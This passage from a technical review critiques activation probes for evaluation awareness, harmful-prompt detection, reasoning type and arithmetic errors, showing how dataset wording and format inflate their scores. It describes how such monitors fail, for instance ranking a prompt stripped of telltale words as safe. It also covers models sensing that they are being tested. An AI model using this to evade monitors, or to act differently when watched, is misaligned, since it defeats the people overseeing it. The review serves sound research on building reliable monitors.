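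The directions also changed with the wording. Noël compared them by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Two directions from the same pair of framings, built on different halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs of framings had an average cosine of 0.37, which corresponds to an angle of about 68 degrees.

The high figure follows from the design. Suppose that the average activation is t + eᵢ when evaluation framing i surrounds the tasks, and t + dⱼ when deployment framing j does, where t is the contribution of the tasks. The direction is then

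(t + eᵢ) − (t + dⱼ) = eᵢ − dⱼ

The tasks cancel, leaving only the difference between the two framings. In real models the cancellation is close but not exact. A direction built from one task had a cosine similarity of 0.9925 with the direction built from all of them. Adding tasks gives a more precise estimate of the effect of those two framings, but it doesn't show how other framings would behave.

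The variation in the directions splits into 27.3 per cent that all pairs share, 39.9 per cent that depends on the evaluation framing and 31.5 per cent that depends on the deployment framing. If the directions have length one, these shares imply a cosine of about 0.27 for two pairs with no framing in common. It should be about 0.67 if they share the evaluation framing and 0.59 if they share the deployment framing. For any pair, 5 of the other 35 share its evaluation framing, 5 share its deployment framing and 25 share neither, so the average should be

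(5 × 0.67 + 5 × 0.59 + 25 × 0.27) / 35 ≈ 0.37

which matches the measured value. For two research groups that write their prompts independently, 0.27 is the more relevant figure.

A cosine of 0.27 is still far above chance, since the cosine between two random directions in a thousand dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.03. The similarity could come from a shared representation of evaluation or from words that recur across the framings. The presence of such words is probably not the whole explanation, because the three deployment framings above mention grading or review only to deny it. Building the directions at layer 0 would show how much of the similarity comes from vocabulary.

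The result for single tasks also depends on the method. With the questions Manek used, a direction built from one question had a cosine similarity of only 0.138 with the full direction. Those questions vary in wording, so a larger set averages over phrasings to some extent, but they all share a question-and-answer format.

### How many framings a fair comparison needs

Noël measured how much the scores depend on the model using generalizability theory, a method from psychology for tests whose results depend on choices such as the examiner or the questions. The method divides the variance of the scores among the parts of the design. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, differences between the models' average scores accounted for only 0.8 per cent of the variance.

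A framing that raised every model's score by the same amount would not affect comparisons between models. The problem is that different framings favour different models, as in the table above. With k pairs of framings and n batches of items, the reliability of a comparison is

M / (M + W/k + I/n + R/(kn))

where M is the variance between the models' average scores, W measures how much the framings change the differences between models, I does the same for batches of items, and R is the remaining variation. Reliability is 1 if the differences in score come entirely from the models, and 0 if the models contribute nothing.

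Noël's published coefficients correspond roughly to M = 1, W = 46, I = 3.4 and R = 5, in units of the variance between models. They give:

| Design | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of framings, one batch of items | 1 / (1 + 46 + 3.4 + 5) | 0.018 |
| One pair of framings, unlimited items | 1 / (1 + 46) | 0.021 |
| Unlimited framings, four batches of items | 1 / (1 + 3.4/4) | 0.54 |

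Collecting more items barely improves reliability, because W is divided only by the number of framings. Averaging over many framings improves it a great deal, but with the four batches in Noël's design, reliability still cannot reach 0.80, a conventional standard, because the four Qwen2.5 models differ too little in their average scores.

Noël's estimate of about nine pairs of framings therefore rests on a more generous assumption, that the models really differ as much as the published scores suggest. Manek's scores for these four models span 0.102, whereas their averages over Noël's framings span only 0.023. The published range is 4.4 times as wide, which makes M about 20 times as large and reduces W/M from 46 to about 2.3. Ignoring the item terms, a reliability of 0.80 requires

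1 / (1 + 2.3/k) = 0.80, so k = 2.3 / 0.25 ≈ 9

Including the item terms for four batches would raise this rough estimate to about 12. The assumption also favours the published studies, because it counts all the spread in scores from a single prompt design as real differences between models.

Other estimates vary widely. On OLMo-2, Noël did not have to assume the variance between models, and the formula gave 10 pairs. The requirement for Qwen2.5 rose to 56 evaluation framings when the evaluation and deployment framings were treated as separate sources of variation, which suits the crossed design better. All these figures come from very few models, so the estimate of nine is better understood as a sign that one framing is far too few than as a target for future studies.

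The share of variance that the models accounted for also differed between families. It was 0.8 per cent on Qwen2.5, 3.2 per cent on Qwen3 and 13.1 per cent on OLMo-2. The reliability of a single-framing comparison was 0.067 on Qwen3 and 0.263 on OLMo-2, both well below 0.80.

Noël wrote 12 versions of the scoring program that all fitted the published description but differed in details such as which layers they included and how they treated line breaks. The choice of version accounted for 27.5 per cent of the variance, more than any other component. At one point, a change in line endings alone reversed the sign of a main result. Averaging over framings does not remove this variation, so researchers also need to publish their exact code and prompts.

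### Word counts on the scoring prompts

Even a direction averaged over many framings needs a set of texts that can test it. Noël trained a bag-of-words classifier on the 400 scoring prompts to predict whether each was labelled "testing" or "deployment". With 725 word features and five-fold cross-validation, its AUROC was 0.993. Shuffled labels gave an average of 0.515, and prompt length alone gave 0.595. (Noël found the same word-count AUROC, 0.993, on a set of harmful and harmless requests.)

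Noël grouped the folds by prompt text. The AUROC was 0.994 without grouping, and grouping barely changed it because the 400 prompts contained 395 distinct texts. At most ten prompts could have had an exact copy in another fold, so there was very little leakage to remove.

A lexical confound accounts for the high score that remained. The testing prompts are mostly artificial multiple-choice questions, and the deployment prompts are requests from real users. The strongest signs of testing were "choice", "choices", "would", "say" and "something". The strongest signs of deployment were "write", "message", "de", "me" and "that". The word "de" probably comes from requests in languages such as Spanish or French. Because these words occur across many prompts, they also predict the label in held-out texts, as "honestly" does in the worked example.

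Broader groups would not remove the confound either. If all the multiple-choice questions formed one group and all the user requests another, holding out either group would leave only one class to train the probe on.

The baseline shows that this dataset cannot be used to distinguish a direction for evaluation from one for multiple-choice questions. It does not show that the evaluation-awareness directions rely on these words. The word classifier's higher AUROC is also not a fair comparison with the probe, because the classifier learned from the labels of the scoring prompts, while the directions came from other prompts and never used those labels.

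### Separating evaluation from benchmark format

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) varied format and context separately to distinguish between them. It used benchmark questions and ordinary user requests as the usual two classes. It then added user requests that a language model had rewritten in benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions, and opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, which served as evaluation prompts in casual form.

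Devbunova trained logistic-regression probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the percentage of each type of prompt that the probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

| Training data | Benchmark questions | Dialogue lines from a benchmark | User requests | User requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual two classes | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four types | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

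The probe trained on the usual two classes classified prompts almost entirely by format and got both new types wrong. Rewriting user requests in formal language without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than a serious tone.

Devbunova interprets the second row as evidence that the probe can learn the context once format no longer predicts the label. But each type of prompt came from its own source or rewriting process, and all four types appeared in both training and test data, so the probe could instead have learned to recognise the dialogue dataset and the style of the rewritten questions. The dialogue lines were also shorter than the other prompts, and a single line of conversation contains little to indicate a test. Ruling out these shortcuts would require holding out whole sources and running a word-count baseline on the same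 split.

### Directions with shuffled meanings

Directions that were never trained on the scoring labels need a different control from ordinary probes. Noël adapted the control task of Hewitt and Liang by shuffling the labels of the prompts that define the direction. For the 203 questions used by Manek, this means tossing a coin for each question to decide which answer counts as the "test" answer:

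d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random

The real direction has a sign of +1 for every question. Random signs remove its consistent meaning but leave the questions, the activations and the rest of the method unchanged. Noël repeated this 200 times and called the average score the floor.

The floor is well above zero for several reasons. The score ignores the direction's sign, so an AUROC of 0.35 counts as much as one of 0.65. The researcher also chooses the best of 24 to 36 layers using the scoring prompts themselves. And multiple-choice questions differ from user requests along many dimensions of the activations, so even an arbitrary direction usually separates them a little. Noël approximates this last effect as

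AUROC ≈ Φ(d′/√2), with d′² ≈ |δ|² / tr(Σ)

where δ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, tr(Σ) is the total variance within the classes over all dimensions, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The larger the difference between the classes relative to the variation within them, the better a random direction performs. This predicts an average AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, compared with a measured 0.599. It explains the rough size of the effect but not the differences between models.

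Noël compared the floor with Manek's published scores for the four smallest Qwen2.5 models. Manek's notebook contained two ways of arranging the prompt, with no record of which had produced the published scores, so Noël tested both. Across these eight comparisons, the floor was between 70 and 116 per cent of the published score. It exceeded the published score only for the 7-billion-parameter model, where the floors were 0.220 and 0.203 and the published score was 0.190.

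The arrangement of the prompt also determined which models passed. The smallest model's published score of 0.211 was about two standard deviations above the floor under one arrangement (0.148), but only slightly above the floor under the other (0.206). One model passed the two-standard-deviation test under the first arrangement and two others passed under the second, so no model passed under both.

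The comparison shows that most of these scores are not good evidence that a direction contains real information about evaluation. It does not show that 70 to 116 per cent of the published score comes from wording, because the floor includes the gain from choosing the best layer. A direction could also contain real information about evaluation and still score no higher than an arbitrary one on a set this easy to separate.

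Nguyen and colleagues found a much lower floor, with an AUROC of 0.517 for random directions, possibly because they tested them at a single layer. If they also averaged the AUROCs without ignoring the sign, values above and below 0.5 would have cancelled. For example, two directions with AUROCs of 0.35 and 0.65 average 0.5, although each separates the classes equally well. Noël did not run the shuffled control on Nguyen and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model, so their score of 0.816 may still be well above its floor.

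### Which published results survive

Chaudhary and colleagues reported that probe scores rise with model size, and the trend remained after the one correction that Noël could apply. Choosing the best layer for each model could create a false trend if it raised the scores of large models more. Noël estimated the gain from this choice for each model and subtracted it, which lowered the correlation between score and size only from +0.600 to +0.561. The gain made up about 30 per cent of a typical score but barely changed with model size.

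Noël did not run the shuffled-direction control on those 15 models, so the trend could still depend on the wording of the questions or the format of the scoring prompts. Running the control would have required new computations on models of up to 70 billion parameters.

Manek's main finding was that the best layer moves from late to early as models grow. Noël found that the curve of AUROC across layers is often nearly flat at the top, so small changes in the data can move its highest point a long way. When Noël resampled the items, the best layer moved across 26 per cent of the network in a typical model and 83 per cent in the most extreme case. The position of a single highest point is therefore too unstable to establish the shift Manek reported, though the shift may be real.

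The decision to leave out Qwen also looks less justified. In Noël's experiment, the small Qwen2.5 models scored higher than the large ones under 18 of the 36 pairs of framings. If the small models had scored highly because they had seen the test data, the pattern should have appeared under most framings. High scores under one prompt are therefore weak evidence of contamination, though this result does not rule it out.

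### Evidence that models may represent being tested

Noël criticizes the measurement but does not show that models lack a representation of being tested. Other experiments suggest that models may have one, although those experiments have some of the same problems.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) first asked models to classify conversations as evaluation or deployment. Several did well on ordinary conversations but failed on Devbunova's four types of prompt. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, fell from an AUROC of 0.644 to 0.491 because it tended to call anything in benchmark format an evaluation. They then trained probes on activations, mainly from two small Gemma 3 models. The probes kept an AUROC above 0.98 even on prompts whose rewriting had lowered the models' own answers to below chance. The activations therefore contained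 information that the models did not use in their answers. This information could be a representation of evaluation, or of wording that the rewriting left in place.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) both read and changed the models' activations. They built directions from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. In all six models they tested, the best layer separated real user requests from an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7. The requests and the benchmark also differ in format, so the AUROC alone has the same weakness as the earlier scores.

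They then pushed the activations of four models towards the evaluation side while the models generated text. Another language model rated from 0 to 3 how clearly each response showed awareness of a test. The average rating rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model, so the directions can affect what a model writes. But a direction built from prompts that mention an evaluator might only make the model more likely to write about evaluators. Without intervention, the direction's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the response would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions.

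## Malicious-prompt probes compared with word counts

Researchers who train probes to detect harmful requests usually take their harmful and harmless examples from different datasets. They often pair AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful instructions, with Alpaca, a large set of everyday instructions such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". The two datasets also differ in authorship, format and vocabulary, so each of these differences predicts the label. The same is true of the prompts used to score evaluation-awareness probes.

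*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports that AdvBench prompts always end with a full stop and Alpaca instructions usually don't, so a classifier could separate the two almost perfectly using only the final punctuation. Llorente-Saguer stripped the final punctuation from every prompt before fitting anything. This removes one difference between the datasets, but researchers can't remove differences they haven't noticed.

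### Why grouping cannot separate harm from source

Suppose all the harmful prompts come from dataset A and all the harmless prompts from dataset B. A split by phrasing or by topic still puts prompts from both datasets in the training and test sets, so a probe that has learned to recognise A will label every test prompt correctly. Holding out a whole dataset would leave only one class to train on, as with the evaluation-awareness prompts.

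A researcher with many datasets can hold out one at a time and still have both classes to train on. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) did this with 18 datasets of jailbreaks, prompt injections (text that tries to override a model's instructions) and ordinary requests. It merged two of the datasets into one group because both were built around the same password-guarding system prompts. According to David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, AUROC was 8 to 16 points lower under this stricter test than under ordinary cross-validation. They add that the dataset-specific features examined in the earlier work did not cause the drop. So ordinary cross-validation had overstated how well the classifiers would do on new sources, but it is unclear which shortcuts were responsible.

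Of the 17 groups in that benchmark, six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. Holding out one of these 11 groups leaves a test set with a single class, for which AUROC is undefined. David and Fomin avoid this in their own experiments by ranking each dataset's malicious prompts against one shared pool of harmless prompts. Any feature that most malicious datasets share and the pool lacks can still raise the score, much as "honestly" did in the worked example.

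### Probes and naive Bayes on the same prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested the usual design on seven malicious datasets and four harmless ones. For each experiment, they combined one malicious dataset with one harmless one and held out a random 20 per cent for testing. A support vector machine classified the last token's vector from the last layer with more than 98 per cent accuracy for every combination of model and datasets.

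They then trained a naive Bayes classifier on the words alone. This method estimates how frequent each word is in the two classes and scores a text by

log [P(M) / P(B)] + Σ nₜ log [P(t | M) / P(t | B)]

where M and B are the malicious and harmless classes, nₜ is the number of times word t occurs in the text, and P(t | M) is the word's share of all words in the malicious training prompts. If "hack" were eight times as common in malicious prompts as in harmless ones, each occurrence would add log 8, or about 2.1, to the score. Wang and colleagues also ran versions with sequences of two and three words. Accuracy ranged from 84 to 100 per cent, and most combinations exceeded 95.

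The naive Bayes scores show that words were enough to do well on these datasets, but not that the probes used words. If harmful content, certain words and a final full stop always occur together, three classifiers that each rely on a different one will all score 100 per cent. They can disagree only on prompts that have some of these features without the others. The datasets contain few or no such prompts, so Wang and colleagues had to make them.

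One result from the original datasets does point to a superficial cue. A probe trained on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval, a set of harmful prompts, was already 94 to 98 per cent accurate at the first layer, depending on the model. The last-token vector has had little processing at that depth, so the probe is unlikely to be using an elaborate representation of harm. A simpler explanation would be that it uses the ending of the prompt, or a few words that a single round of attention can pick up.

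### Harmless content in the same sentence frame

Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then used the cleaned prompts to test probes trained on the originals. For two of the datasets, they also asked GPT-4o to reword the cleaned prompts, keeping the meaning but changing the sentence structure.

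The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with Alpaca as the harmless training data, were as follows (accuracy in per cent):

| Malicious dataset | Original prompts | Harmless content, same frame | Harmless content, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 100.0 | 17.0 | – |
| JailbreakBench | 98.6 | 9.0 | – |

The right answer in the last two columns is "harmless", so an accuracy of 20.6 per cent means the probe called 79.4 per cent of the cleaned AdvBench prompts malicious. Across three models, two harmless training sets and four malicious ones, accuracy was between 8 and 37 per cent on cleaned prompts and between 83 and 100 per cent after rewording.

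One passage in the paper predicts that a probe that really understood harm would do worse on cleaned prompts, which would reverse the meaning of the result. This makes sense only if "malicious" is still the correct label for those prompts. The later discussion treats "harmless" as correct, and the recovery after rewording fits only this reading. If "malicious" were correct, the probe would have called 96 per cent of the reworded, harmless AdvBench prompts malicious.

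In the original prompts, the content, sentence frame and source are all associated with the "malicious" label. The first replacement changes the content and keeps the frame, so the false alarms show the frame's effect without harmful content. Rewording then changes the frame and keeps the harmless content. For AdvBench, the first replacement lowered the share of prompts that the probe classified as malicious by about 20 points, to 79.4 per cent, and rewording lowered it to 4.0 per cent. The frame thus had much more influence than the content, though the content, or the words that express it, had some.

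However, Wang and colleagues did not test reworded versions of the harmful originals. If the probe had called the reworded versions harmless too, it would be responding almost entirely to the frame, or perhaps to GPT-4o's style. If it had still called them malicious, it would be detecting harmful content as well and raising false alarms when only the frame is present. The published figures are consistent with both cases, which have very different implications for a monitor.

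The cleaned prompts are also not entirely neutral. GPT-4o was told to replace harmful words with harmless ones that sound or look like them, for example by changing "launder money" to "lauder clothes". A model might well represent such a phrase as a slightly garbled version of the original. Rewording would probably remove some of these resemblances, so the frame may not account for the whole recovery.

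Trigger words also caused false alarms by themselves. XSTest includes harmless prompts that contain alarming words, and the probes flagged 40 to 80 per cent of these as malicious.

Wang and colleagues argue that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to use this understanding. When they asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was malicious, the models were right 96.5 to 100 per cent of the time. But these figures are for the original AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly prompts, on which wording alone also gives high accuracy. Asking the models about the cleaned prompts would be a better test.

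### Accuracy when the test set has one class

Before changing any wording, Wang and colleagues found that the probes failed on other datasets. A probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions reached 99.4 per cent accuracy on held-out prompts from those two sources, but 7.5 per cent on HarmBench, which contains only malicious prompts.

That figure alone doesn't show whether the probe can still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. Suppose three harmful prompts from a new source get probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, and three harmless ones get 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. With a threshold of 0.5, accuracy on the harmful prompts is zero. But every harmful prompt scores above every harmless one, so the AUROC is 1 and lowering the threshold would be enough to separate the two groups.

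The same probe was 94.2 per cent accurate on Dolly, a set of harmless prompts, so it flagged 5.8 per cent of those. Let f be the share of harmless prompts flagged and t the share of harmful ones. One pair of values limits the AUROC only to the range

from t(1 − f) to 1 − f(1 − t)

which here runs from 0.07 to 0.95. The published accuracies are therefore compatible with a very good ranking and with a reversed one. If the scores of both sets followed normal distributions with the same spread, the AUROC would be about 0.54, and no threshold would rescue the probe. That is a plausible guess, but Wang and colleagues would have had to report the AUROC to settle it.

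For Llama-3.1 70B, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 0.5 per cent of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 5.4 per cent of the harmless prompts in Dolly, which is worse than guessing. The format of the prompts may explain this. If the harmful training prompts were mostly questions and the harmless ones, from Alpaca, were mostly instructions, the probe could have learned to flag questions. It would then miss most of HarmBench, which consists largely of instructions.

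Thresholds shift between datasets. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90 per cent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, another dataset. The AUROC on OR-Bench was between 0.67 and 0.84, so the probes ranked prompts considerably better than their accuracy at that threshold would suggest.

A monitor can always catch more harmful prompts by flagging more prompts overall. To account for this, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, set each monitor's threshold so that it flags exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refuses, then compare how many harmful prompts it catches.

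The cleaned prompts also contain only one class, so AUROC can't be computed on them alone. It would be informative to compute it between the original malicious prompts and their cleaned versions. Each pair has the same frame, so a probe that responded only to frames would score 0.5, and any score above that would come from the content or the words that express it.

### Reversed rankings after removing predictive words

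*The Illusion of Intent*, a paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, trained probes for malicious intent on several language models and then removed, rather than replaced, the words that best predicted the label. The AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10.

An AUROC below 0.10 means the remaining text still distinguished the two classes, but the probes usually ranked them in the wrong order. If the probes had lost all their information, the AUROC would have been about 0.5.

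This can happen because a probe learns all its weights together. Suppose telltale words add 4 to the score of a harmful prompt and the rest of the prompt subtracts 1, while both parts of a harmless prompt contribute 0. The scores are 3 and 0, so the probe ranks the two prompts correctly. Without the telltale words, the scores are −1 and 0, and the ranking reverses. The −1 caused no errors in training because the telltale words always outweighed it.

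The removal itself could also cause the reversal. Harmful prompts probably lose more words than harmless ones, which leaves them shorter and more fragmentary, and the probe may happen to classify such texts as harmless. The reversal would then be little evidence of how the probe classifies natural prompts.

For directions fitted without labels, Llorente-Saguer ignores the sign, as the evaluation-awareness studies did, and reports the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC. An AUROC of 0.10 would therefore be reported as 0.90. This would be misleading for a monitor already in use, because nobody would know that its scores needed reversing, and the monitor would rank an attacker who avoided the telltale words among the safest users.

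Deleting words has a more basic problem than replacing them, because it can remove the harmful intent itself. "How to make a bomb" is no longer a harmful request without its last word, so even a perfect detector of harmful intent should be unable to label it. A fall to 0.5 would therefore have been weak evidence that the probes count keywords. The fall below 0.10 shows that something other than intent drives the scores of the edited prompts, but it may not drive the scores of the originals.

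*The Illusion of Intent* also compares harmful and harmless prompts that share their vocabulary, which avoids this problem, and reports further weaknesses in probes on these prompts. In a small pilot, training probes on such pairs made them substantially more robust on pairs of this kind. Mishra and colleagues cite a similar result by Schwarz, in which the AUROC of activation probes fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 on harmful and harmless prompts about the same topic. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* found that probes for other behaviours, such as sycophancy, also do worse without the text that reveals the behaviour.

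### Removing a confound that coincides with the label

Instead of editing the texts, a researcher can try to subtract the confound from the activations. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, did this for probes that seemed to show that a model reasons differently on different kinds of problem. The dataset has the same design as the malicious-prompt studies, with three classes instead of two:

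| Type of reasoning | Source | Answer options |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive: applying rules | LogiQA 2.0, logic problems | 4 |
| Inductive: generalising from cases | ARC-Challenge, science questions | 4 |
| Abductive: finding the best explanation | αNLI, pairs of observations | 2 |

Probes for the type of reasoning were trained on the last prompt token's activations in Qwen3-14B, using 250 problems from each source. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100 per cent at layer 32 of 40. A probe for the source necessarily reached 100 per cent at that layer too, because the types of reasoning and the sources divide the problems into the same three groups.

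Sahoo and colleagues then described each problem by its source, its number of options and the length of the model's response. They used ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) to predict the activations from this description, subtracted the predictions, and trained a new probe on the remainder. The new probe's accuracy was about 33.5 per cent, against 33.3 for chance, and they concluded that format accounted for the entire separation.

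The subtraction would have given much the same result if the model had represented the three types of reasoning perfectly. Suppose one number in the activation vector is 10 for every deductive problem and 0 for all the others, because the model tracks deduction. Every deductive problem comes from LogiQA, so the regression can predict this number exactly from the source, and the subtraction leaves 0 for every problem.

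The same holds for noisy activations. In an ordinary regression that includes an indicator for each source, the residuals r (what remains after the subtraction) add up to zero within each source:

Σ rᵢ = 0, summed over the problems from any one source

Each type of reasoning then has an average residual of zero, so the classes' contributions to the fitted weights cancel, as they did for word counts in Leung's negation experiment. Logistic regression does best with all its weights at zero, and its accuracy is at chance. Ridge regression subtracts slightly less than ordinary regression, but the difference is probably small with 250 problems per source.

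Sahoo and colleagues concede that controlling for the source may remove genuine signal. They suggest removing only the number of options and the response length, but leave that analysis to future work. It would be more informative, since neither variable coincides exactly with the type of reasoning, but it would still leave differences in topic and vocabulary. The probe remained nearly perfect when the dataset contained only LogiQA and ARC, which both have four options.

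One of their other controls looks wrong. A classifier that received only the number of options scored 33.3 per cent. Two options always mean an abductive problem, and guessing "deductive" for every problem with four options is right half the time, so the best score is

(250 + 250) / 750 = 66.7 per cent

Either the classifier did not use the feature or the data did not record it properly.

They also looked for evidence outside the probes. They compared the model's written reasoning with a description of each type, and the closest description matched the intended type in 42.5 per cent of cases. They took this as a sign that the model used one largely uniform strategy, but with several hundred problems, 42.5 per cent is clearly above the 33.3 per cent expected by chance. Pushing the activations from one type towards another led the model to correct 40.0 per cent of its earlier mistakes, compared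 with 31.7 per cent for random directions. That test used at most 15 problems, so it could have missed a fairly large effect.

The experiment does show that 100 per cent accuracy on these sources is no evidence of separate kinds of reasoning. Testing whether they exist would require each type of reasoning in more than one source, or several types within one source. The regression could then estimate the effect of the source from problems of the same type, and subtracting that effect would preserve any differences between types. Similarly, if all the harmful prompts come from AdvBench and all the harmless ones from Alpaca, removing the source from the activations reduces every linear probe to chance, whatever it had detected.

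### Probes and text classifiers on unfamiliar prompts

Some probes do carry over to new sources. Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction for each of 12 small models, using 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts. The average AUROC was 0.982 on an evaluation set that included three collections not used for fitting, one of which was XSTest's harmless prompts. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that such probes learn only the quirks of their training datasets.

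However, the evaluation set also contained more prompts from AdvBench and Alpaca, which would have raised the average. The two new harmful collections, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, consist of short, direct requests like those in AdvBench, so a probe could transfer to them by relying on the shared format. The main comparisons were with random directions, perplexity (how surprising the model finds the text) and dedicated safety classifiers, none of which shows how well word counts would have done.

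Tsatsos compared probes with text classifiers on prompts with alarming words in both classes. Each fold held out a type of XSTest prompt together with its contrasting type. The probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 across four models, and the best text classifier had 0.73. In this test, the activations clearly contained information that the text classifiers missed.

The probes' lead over the text classifier was smaller on OR-Bench, where they had to separate 655 toxic prompts from 1,319 harmless ones that sound harmful, without any retraining. The text classifier's AUROC was 0.64. The probes reached 0.67 on Llama-3.1-8B, where the uncertainty intervals overlapped, and 0.70, 0.75 and 0.84 on three Qwen models. Testing only one model could therefore have suggested a gain as small as 0.03 or as large as 0.20.

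The choice of harmless prompts made an even bigger difference. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the alarming but harmless OR-Bench prompts and at most 3 per cent of Alpaca instructions. If Alpaca had been the only harmless class, the probes would have seemed to raise almost no false alarms.

Mishra and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 15 models. They tested harmful and harmless requests that had been reworded, framed persuasively or wrapped in jailbreak-style text, and trained their text classifiers on the same examples as the probes. In every model, TF-IDF ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones more reliably than Latent Guard, a published monitor that compares a prompt's activations with the average for each group. Ordinary linear probes did better than Latent Guard, but only about as well as a classifier on sentence embeddings, which are vectors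 that a small separate model produces to summarise a text's meaning. The activations may therefore have contained information beyond individual words, but none that required the large model.

Those results are for activations at the last token of the user's request. Activations from just before the reply begins gave better detection. At the same rate of false alarms, the monitor caught 44 per cent of harmful prompts, compared with 32 per cent for the model's own refusals. But its scores closely followed whether each model refused, including refusals in unusual words that the automatic count had missed. Such a monitor can outperform word counts without being an independent check on the model, because a prompt that gets the model to comply will tend to lower the monitor's score too.

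## Truth and correctness probes on reworded and unseen problems

Some probes score almost the same on a grouped split as on a row split. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, trained probes to detect a wrong intermediate result in an arithmetic problem. On a row split, the best AUROC for each model was between 0.991 and 0.997. Keeping all versions of a problem in the same fold changed these values by at most 0.003.

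The dataset has 500 problems from 12 templates, on topics such as percentages, rates and compound interest. Each problem takes two to four steps. A program calculated the correct intermediate results, then made copies in which one intermediate result is wrong and the later steps follow from it. Each problem has one to three corrupted copies, for 1,400 texts in all.

The errors fall into five types. Goel and colleagues also trained the probes on four types at a time and tested them on the fifth. The table gives an invented example of each type and the range of AUROC across models when that type was held out.

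| Error type | Example | AUROC when held out |
|---|---|---|
| Off by one | 40 becomes 41 | 0.916–0.992 |
| Wrong operator | 8 × 5 gives 13 | 0.930–1.00 |
| Wrong unit | 40 minutes becomes 40 hours | 1.00 |
| Wrong magnitude | 40 becomes 400 | 1.00 |
| Wrong percentage base | 30 per cent becomes 70 per cent | 0.987–1.00 |

There is a little less evidence than there appears to be. Two of the five models are Qwen3-4B with and without extended reasoning, and their scores in both tests are identical to three decimals, so there are effectively four models. The behavioural results cover 258 texts per model (86 problems under three conditions), so the probes may also have used far fewer than 1,400.

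### What holding out problems and error types rules out

Every problem in this dataset appears both with and without an error, so recognising a problem does not reveal the label. It could even mislead the probe, as it did with Kirin's opposite-label pairs. There was therefore little leakage for grouping by problem to remove, and the score would probably have stayed high whatever the probe was detecting.

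Goel and colleagues' grouped split can't also keep templates apart, although they write that it does. With 500 problems from 12 templates, there are about 42 problems per template. Holding out a fifth of the problems at random leaves about 33 per template in the training set, so the probe was never tested on an unfamiliar template. Holding out whole templates would be easy, because the template used for each problem is available in the program.

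Templates matter here because the program drew its numbers from fixed lists. Suppose a template multiplies a price of 10, 20 or 50 by a small whole number. Every correct result is a multiple of 10, so a classifier that can't multiply could still mark 61 and 23 as wrong. This cue works for several types of error, so holding out one type doesn't remove it, just as holding out phrasings did not remove "honestly" in the worked example. The perfect scores for wrong units and magnitudes fit this explanation, since those errors change the text most visibly, but those errors would also be the easiest for a model that checked the arithmetic.

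The test on held-out error types may have another weakness. Goel and colleagues pooled the clean texts across the five tests, so the probe seems to have been trained and tested on the same clean texts. A probe tends to give low error scores to clean texts it was trained on, so the corrupted texts could rank higher partly because they were new.

### An AUROC of 0.91 at layer 0

The study has no text-only baseline. It compares the probes with six "surface signals", such as entropy and the gap between the two most likely next tokens, and the best of these reached only 0.694. These signals measure how uncertain the model is about the words it generates, not how well the digits and units in the prompt predict the label. Goel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some of those digits and units correlate with the label.

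The closest result to a text baseline is in an appendix: a probe on averaged layer-0 vectors has an AUROC of about 0.91. This figure appears to be for Qwen2.5-3B, whose best score with averaged vectors at any layer was 0.986. Goel and colleagues attribute the high layer-0 score to the average including tokens that come after the model has processed the error. But at layer 0 the model has not processed anything, so the score can only reflect the tokens themselves, as with Leung's sentiment probe.

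A probe on the last token's vector had an AUROC of 0.500 at layer 0, which rose by between 0.38 and 0.41 after a single layer. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that the signal comes from computation and not from token identity. But the increase only brings the AUROC to about 0.9, close to that of a probe on the averaged embeddings, so the layer may only have moved word information to the last position. The later rise from 0.9 to 0.99 is better evidence that the model does something with the numbers.

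Researchers could test for arithmetic more directly by making each number appear equally often as a right and a wrong result. For example, 61 would be wrong after 3 × 20 in one problem and right after 3 × 20 + 1 in another. No single token would then predict the label, as in Leung's experiment with negated adjectives.

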